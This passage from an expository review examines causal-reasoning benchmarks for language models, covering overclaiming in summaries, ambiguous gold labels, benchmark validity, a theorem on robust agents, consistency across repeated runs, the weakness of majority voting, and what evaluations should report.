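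|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Original, with a note that the design can't establish causes | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original, with the note and feedback labelled "AI" | 59.4% | 30.3% |
| Rewritten to describe only associations | 49.6% | 89.8% |

The 99.3% figure is not very alarming, because a faithful summary of a causal claim is also causal. The 89.8% figure is worse, because the model added causal claims to abstracts that made none. Half of the readers also added causal claims to these abstracts.

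All three changes made readers less likely to agree that the study provided causal evidence. The effect was −0.4 for the note (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.19) and −0.3 for the rewriting (−0.43 to −0.07), which the researchers call medium-sized. The average reader still leaned towards agreeing. The note's effect on readers' summaries was not statistically significant. There was also no evidence that any of the changes affected whether readers thought changing the supposed cause would change the outcome.

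The team then tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 articles each. With prompts for plain language or real-world significance, the summaries contained unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did. The average rate fell to 5.0% with prompts for caution.

This apparently easy fix may also remove sound causal claims. The study could measure only whether models avoided unsupported ones, because the team had deliberately excluded study designs that can support causal claims. A prompt that also removed the causal finding from a summary of a randomised trial would have scored just as well. The experiment also doesn't show how the models' summaries affect what people believe, because the readers never saw them.

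*Narrative License*, the University of Pennsylvania research group's own page, also states that models can describe the same paper differently depending on the user's beliefs, but it gives no figures.

### Who decides that a case is underdetermined

Two of Chang's cases are almost the same. In one, Alice presses a button and a light turns on. The question is whether the light would have stayed off if she hadn't pressed the button, and the gold answer is "conditional" because the scenario doesn't say whether anything else could have turned it on. In the other, Bob presses a red button and a machine beeps. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" for the same reason, but Chang counts this as a failure because the button is the natural explanation.

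In one *CausalT5K* case, Maria's alarm fails in a power cut and she is late for work. The gold answer is that she would otherwise have been on time, which assumes that nothing else would have delayed her, since the scenario mentions no other cause. Another case asks whether Portland's basketball team would have won six championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan. The gold answer is that nobody can tell, but according to the explanation, he probably wouldn't have won the same six there, which is a reason to answer "no".

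Strictly speaking, the evidence leaves almost every causal claim about the real world unsettled, because there could always be a hidden cause. People settle such questions by assuming that nothing unusual is going on, and how readily they should assume this depends on how harmful a mistake would be. The assumption is sensible for a beeping machine, but for a new drug, a model should check who received it and why.

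Chang acknowledges that ambiguity is subjective and that scores on these cases measure agreement with the annotation guidelines. The annotators agreed on every final label, but the labels don't show how much the annotators disagreed at first. Publishing the original votes would show which cases have a clear answer and which depend on the reader.

Item writers could also state the assumption that only the button can make the machine beep. The answer would then be "yes", and a matching item without that statement would test whether the model notices that the assumption is missing. Scorers could accept "yes, unless something else set it off" for both Alice and Bob. That reply is more useful than either label alone because it gives the likely answer and the condition it depends on.

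## From a causal score to a judgement of reliability

Suppose a model scores 95% on a causal benchmark, and a hospital is considering using it to advise on treatment. To rely on that score, the hospital has to accept three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored well | Sound gold answers, enough items, repeated runs | 38 right out of 40 is 95%, but the model's true rate could be as low as 83% |
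| The model can reason causally | Tests that rule out other ways of getting the answers | The model used a shortcut |
| The model will be reliable in the hospital | Results that forecast how it does on the hospital's own cases | The hospital's cases differ from the items |

The claim about causal reasoning depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations (2026)* describes two signs of it. Scores on tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If CLadder and CounterBench both measure causal reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and neither score should just reflect arithmetic skill.

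The claim that a causal score shows how well a model will perform in a hospital depends on the test's predictive validity, which is how well it forecasts performance elsewhere. A quiz on medical facts might predict how useful a model is to doctors without measuring causal reasoning. A test can also measure causal reasoning but predict performance poorly, since a model that reasons perfectly from a stated causal graph might fail in a hospital where nobody has drawn one.

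Benchmark builders often provide little of this evidence. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53% of the papers gave some evidence of construct validity, 35% compared the benchmark with others like it, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers papers only up to 2024, so it excludes most of the newer causal benchmarks.

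Bean and colleagues also give the AIME as an example of a test that would forecast badly. Students take this mathematics exam without a calculator, so the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how the model handles larger numbers. CLadder has a similar weakness, because its items rarely include a reversal like the one in the hospital's records.

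### What a robust agent must have learned

There is a theoretical reason to expect causal knowledge and reliability to go together. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which copes well with a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Their theorem has four main premises:

- The agent makes a decision that earns a numerical payoff, and we know how the payoff works.
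- The decision doesn't affect the things in the environment that determine the payoff. Predictions usually meet this condition.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, so no single decision is always best.
- The agent's expected payoff stays within a fixed margin of the best possible one after any "local" intervention, or any random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the values of the others, for example by fixing it or adding a constant. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain.

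Regret is the shortfall from the best possible payoff. If regret is always zero, then for almost all such tasks, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that affects the payoff. If regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal relations.

The hospital's untreated patients provide a simplified example. Of the severe cases, 70% fail to recover, compared with 20% of the mild ones. A program that can't see the patient must predict whether he will recover, and it earns a point for each correct prediction. We can work out both percentages just by watching when its predictions change:

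1. Imagine an intervention that makes the patient severely ill with probability r and otherwise guarantees recovery. The chance that he fails to recover is 0.7r. The best prediction therefore switches to "won't recover" when r passes 0.5/0.7, or 71.4%. Anyone who sees the switch there can divide 0.5 by 0.714 and get 70%.
2. Now imagine one that makes him mildly ill with probability s and otherwise prevents recovery. The chance that he fails to recover is 0.2s + (1 − s), so the best prediction switches when s passes 62.5%. Solving for the unknown figure gives 20%.

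We can therefore infer from the program's predictions that severity affects recovery, and by how much, even if the program contains nothing that looks like a causal graph. If it switched at 75% in step 1, we would infer 67% instead of 70%. Switching late would mean at most five fewer correct predictions in a hundred, so we can infer an almost correct causal model from a program whose decisions are almost perfect.

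Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes.

### Why the theorem doesn't validate a benchmark

The theorem doesn't imply that a robust agent would do well on written causal questions. The agent's causal model may exist only in its pattern of decisions, and the theorem doesn't require the agent to be able to put that model into words. The model also covers only what affects the payoff in one environment. A perfect predictor of the hospital's recoveries might have no information about economics and be unable to solve a Corr2Cause item.

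The theorem also doesn't cover counterfactuals, the top rung of Pearl's ladder. It guarantees a model that can answer questions about associations and interventions. All of those questions have the same answers in Worlds A and B, from the example of the untreated patient who didn't recover, so an agent could be perfectly robust in the theorem's sense and still not know which world it was in.

A good benchmark score doesn't establish the theorem's premise either, which requires good decisions after every local intervention on every relevant variable, including variables the agent can't observe. No list of written items could test that. The converse theorem doesn't help much, because it requires an accurate causal model of the environment. Most deduction items supply the graph, so a model can do well on them without knowing anything about the hospital. Even a model that has the right structure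 may not use it. GPT-4o, for example, correctly listed the events in a story and then contradicted its list.

The theorem also doesn't cover the hospital's most important decision, whether to treat, because treatment affects recovery and so breaks the second premise. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such decisions, since they use that premise mainly to simplify the proof. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models (2026)* cites a follow-up titled "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation".

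I think the theorem is more useful for interpreting failures than successes. Where its conditions hold, an agent whose decisions reflect a badly wrong causal model of the hospital must do badly after at least one possible change. This is a reason to test a model's causal knowledge of the place where people will use it. But the theorem doesn't show how likely the damaging change is, and a wrong answer to a written question may only reflect a poor prompt.

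### Right on average and right every time

An average score can also hide how often a model fails someone who needs several right answers. Suppose the hospital asks four related questions about each patient, and any wrong answer would spoil the advice. If the model gets 95% of questions right and its errors are independent, it gets all four right for about 81% of patients (0.95⁴).

The share of patients who get sound advice depends on how the errors are spread across patients. If the model gets all four questions wrong for some patients and none wrong for the others, 95% of patients get sound advice. If no patient gets more than one wrong answer, only 80% do. From a benchmark that reports only the 95% accuracy, the hospital can't tell whether to expect bad advice for one patient in twenty or one in five.

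*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. It tested 18 models on 544 questions in families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

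The top five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single attempt. But when they had to get every member of a family right consistently, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The consistency measure must involve more than one attempt at each question. With one attempt, a model that was 96% accurate would pass at least 84% of the families, no matter how its errors were distributed, but one of the top five models passed only 80.5%. If the measure requires four attempts at each question, a 97% accurate model with independent errors would pass 61% of the families. The actual scores are much higher, so the errors probably recur on particular questions.

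*Humanity's First Exam* is a general test, and only two of its 136 families concern causal or counterfactual reasoning. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. An original question was kept only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, so the failure rates would probably be lower on ordinary easy questions. The results show that models can have a near-perfect average and still be inconsistent often, but they do not show how consistent models are on causal questions.

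CausalDS provides some evidence on that, because Leban and colleagues gave each agent every task three times. The table shows results, as percentages, for tasks with a definite answer on the realistic exam.

| Agent | Average | Right all three times | Right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8 | 64.7 | 82.4 |
| K2-MoVA | 72.1 | 58.8 | 85.3 |
| K3 | 66.7 | 52.9 | 82.4 |

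GLM 5.3 and K2-MoVA have almost the same average, but GLM was right on every run for more tasks. This difference could be due to chance, since the 95% intervals overlap heavily (53% to 76% for GLM and 44% to 74% for K2-MoVA). The difference between the columns is clearer, as K3 could solve 82% of the tasks but was right on every run for only 53%.

Most of GLM's errors recurred on the same tasks, since with independent errors it would have been right all three times on only 39% of tasks. Recurring errors are easier to manage because the hospital can identify the kind of case the model always gets wrong and send those cases to a doctor. If the model gets a case wrong only one time in three, a single check may well miss the error.

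### Reliability as something to measure separately

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow four questions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Does the system behave the same way each time? Does it keep working when conditions change? Can it predict when it is likely to fail? How much harm do its failures do?

One way to measure whether an agent's results repeat is to run each task several times, find the success rate p for each task, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. Two agents with the same 80% overall success rate can score differently. An agent that always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent with an 80% chance on every task scores 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

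The study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and a customer service simulation. It ran each task five times unchanged and in five rewordings, and made some of the agents' tools fail. Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

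These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one agent design, and neither benchmark concerns causal reasoning. They are still good evidence against assuming that reliability rises in step with accuracy, and I see no reason why causal tasks would be an exception.

### Why a vote may not help

When a model gives inconsistent answers, people commonly ask it the same question several times and keep the most frequent answer. This works if all correct answers are the same, but a causal question can have several correct answers. For example, an analyst may be able to remove confounding by adjusting for Z₁, for Z₂ or for both.

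Suppose a model gives one of four equally common valid answers 60% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 40%. If the most common answer across repeated samples is chosen, the mistake wins because each valid answer gets only about 15% of the votes. Taking more samples makes this outcome more certain. The mistake would still win if there were only two equally common valid answers, with 30% each.

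In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) examined groups of eight answers to questions with several valid answers. An invalid answer was the most common in 226 (39%) of the 576 groups that contained at least one valid answer.

CALVER checks each candidate answer against a causal graph. It tests whether the answer addresses the right question, whether the proposed adjustment blocks the back-door paths, whether any calculation gives the same result when repeated, and whether the conclusion follows. It then picks the answer with the highest score, or the first of these if there is a tie. CALVER chose a valid answer 42.1% of the time, compared with about 31% for voting and for a model trained to rate answers. For one small model, increasing the number of answers from 8 to 32 raised CALVER's success rate from 45% to 58%, while voting never got above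 33%.

The main comparison favours CALVER, because the graders used the same rule as CALVER to decide which answers were valid. But CALVER also beat voting by 14 to 24 points when the models had to build the graph from a written description and the graders used the original graph. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, so a frontier model might make fewer repeated mistakes. Extracting the graph once and computing the answer worked better than checking separate answers when the text stated the graph clearly.

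CALVER can't check whether the graph is correct, so it would accept an adjustment for severity alone even if the hospital's graph wrongly left out age.

The experiment also matters for how testers measure consistency. A model that recommends adjusting for Z₁ in one run and Z₂ in the next may be right both times, and a model can be perfectly consistent by repeating the same mistake. In a checked subset, 11 of the 21 valid answers that CALVER chose differed from the benchmark's listed answer, so exact matching would have marked those 11 wrong.

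### Whether a causal score adds anything to a general one

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a similar figure, 79.4%, for another set of benchmarks.

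Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so correlations among current models may be lower.

General capability could make a causal benchmark seem to predict reliability when it adds nothing. Suppose causal scores have a correlation of 0.7 with general capability, and general capability has a correlation of 0.8 with success in hospitals. Causal scores would then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 with success in hospitals even if causal reasoning made no difference. To find out whether they add anything, researchers can calculate the partial correlation:

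r(causal, success | general) = (r_cs − r_cg × r_gs) / √[(1 − r_cg²)(1 − r_gs²)]

Here c is the causal score, s is success and g is general capability. With r_cs = 0.56, the partial correlation between c and s, controlling for g, is zero. If r_cs were 0.70, it would be about 0.33, which would suggest that the causal score adds information about success beyond general capability. Confirming a correlation of that size would take about 70 models, and most of the causal studies in the earlier sections tested fewer than 20.

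No published study seems to have shown that causal scores predict behaviour in deployment better than general capability does. *AGC-Bench (2026)*, a creativity benchmark, makes a similar check by testing whether its main factor just reflects general capability. With capability controlled for, one factor still explained 76.8% of the variation across kinds of creative task, down from 81.5%. This supports the idea that creativity is a separate ability, but it doesn't show that the score predicts anything outside the benchmark.

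Weak evidence suggests that causal tests measure something other reasoning tests don't. *CLEAR-3K (2025)* tests whether models can tell if one statement explains another. Across 21 models, performance stayed below 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although larger models did better on other reasoning tasks. Smaller models rejected too many explanations, and larger ones accepted too many. This result could come from a causal weakness that size doesn't fix, or from disputed gold answers.

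Chen and colleagues' comparison of ACED's two suites, which ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro very differently, is the closest thing to a predictive test. But both suites are simulations, so the comparison doesn't show which score better predicts success in a real greenhouse.

Rankings can change even between two versions of the same test. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. For planning, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 among the 20 teams that could be compared. For carrying out tasks, it was −0.13 among 13 teams, but with so few teams the true value could be anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.45.

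Patel and colleagues propose testing whether a ranking holds on unseen items, on a different kind of equipment, and after changes in wording. A causal version could rank models on questions about confounding in one hospital and check whether the ranking holds for questions about selection bias in another. This would take less work than following models in deployment, and a ranking that failed the test would be a poor guide to performance in settings that differ even more.

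### What a causal evaluation should report

The hospital can't judge reliability from one percentage. The table lists results that would help, and most of them need only extra runs or a different way of counting.

| What to report | How to report it | What it helps the hospital judge |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | Scores for guessing, a simple classifier and people, by question type | Whether the items require causal reasoning |
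| General capability | Each model's score on broad benchmarks, beside its causal score | Whether the causal score adds information |
| Repeats | The share of items right every time, sometimes and never | Whether one good answer is likely to recur |
| Paired items | The share of pairs with both answers right | Whether answers follow the causal structure |
| Abstention | Sound claims accepted, unsound claims rejected and unanswerable questions declined | Whether the model is too credulous or too cautious |
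| Elicitation | The exact prompt, worked examples, reasoning setting, tools and number of attempts | Whether the result applies to the hospital's set-up |

Elicitation, the way testers get answers from a model, can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-5.5 scored 50% on CounterBench in one study and 84% in another. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases? (2026)* varied the content and prompts of causal questions in eight ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements hardly changed, while other models' depended on the conditions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often made judgements more stable. A hospital that plans to use short prompts without reasoning should look for results obtained that way, or rerun the test with such prompts.

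The number of items limits what even a perfect score can show. ACED's evaluation set has 54 worlds, and a model that made no errors on 54 independent cases could still have a true error rate of about 5%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, the hospital would need about 300 cases without an error. Those cases should come from its own records, with answers from trials where possible, because correct answers about invented words would not establish the model's error rate on hospital cases.
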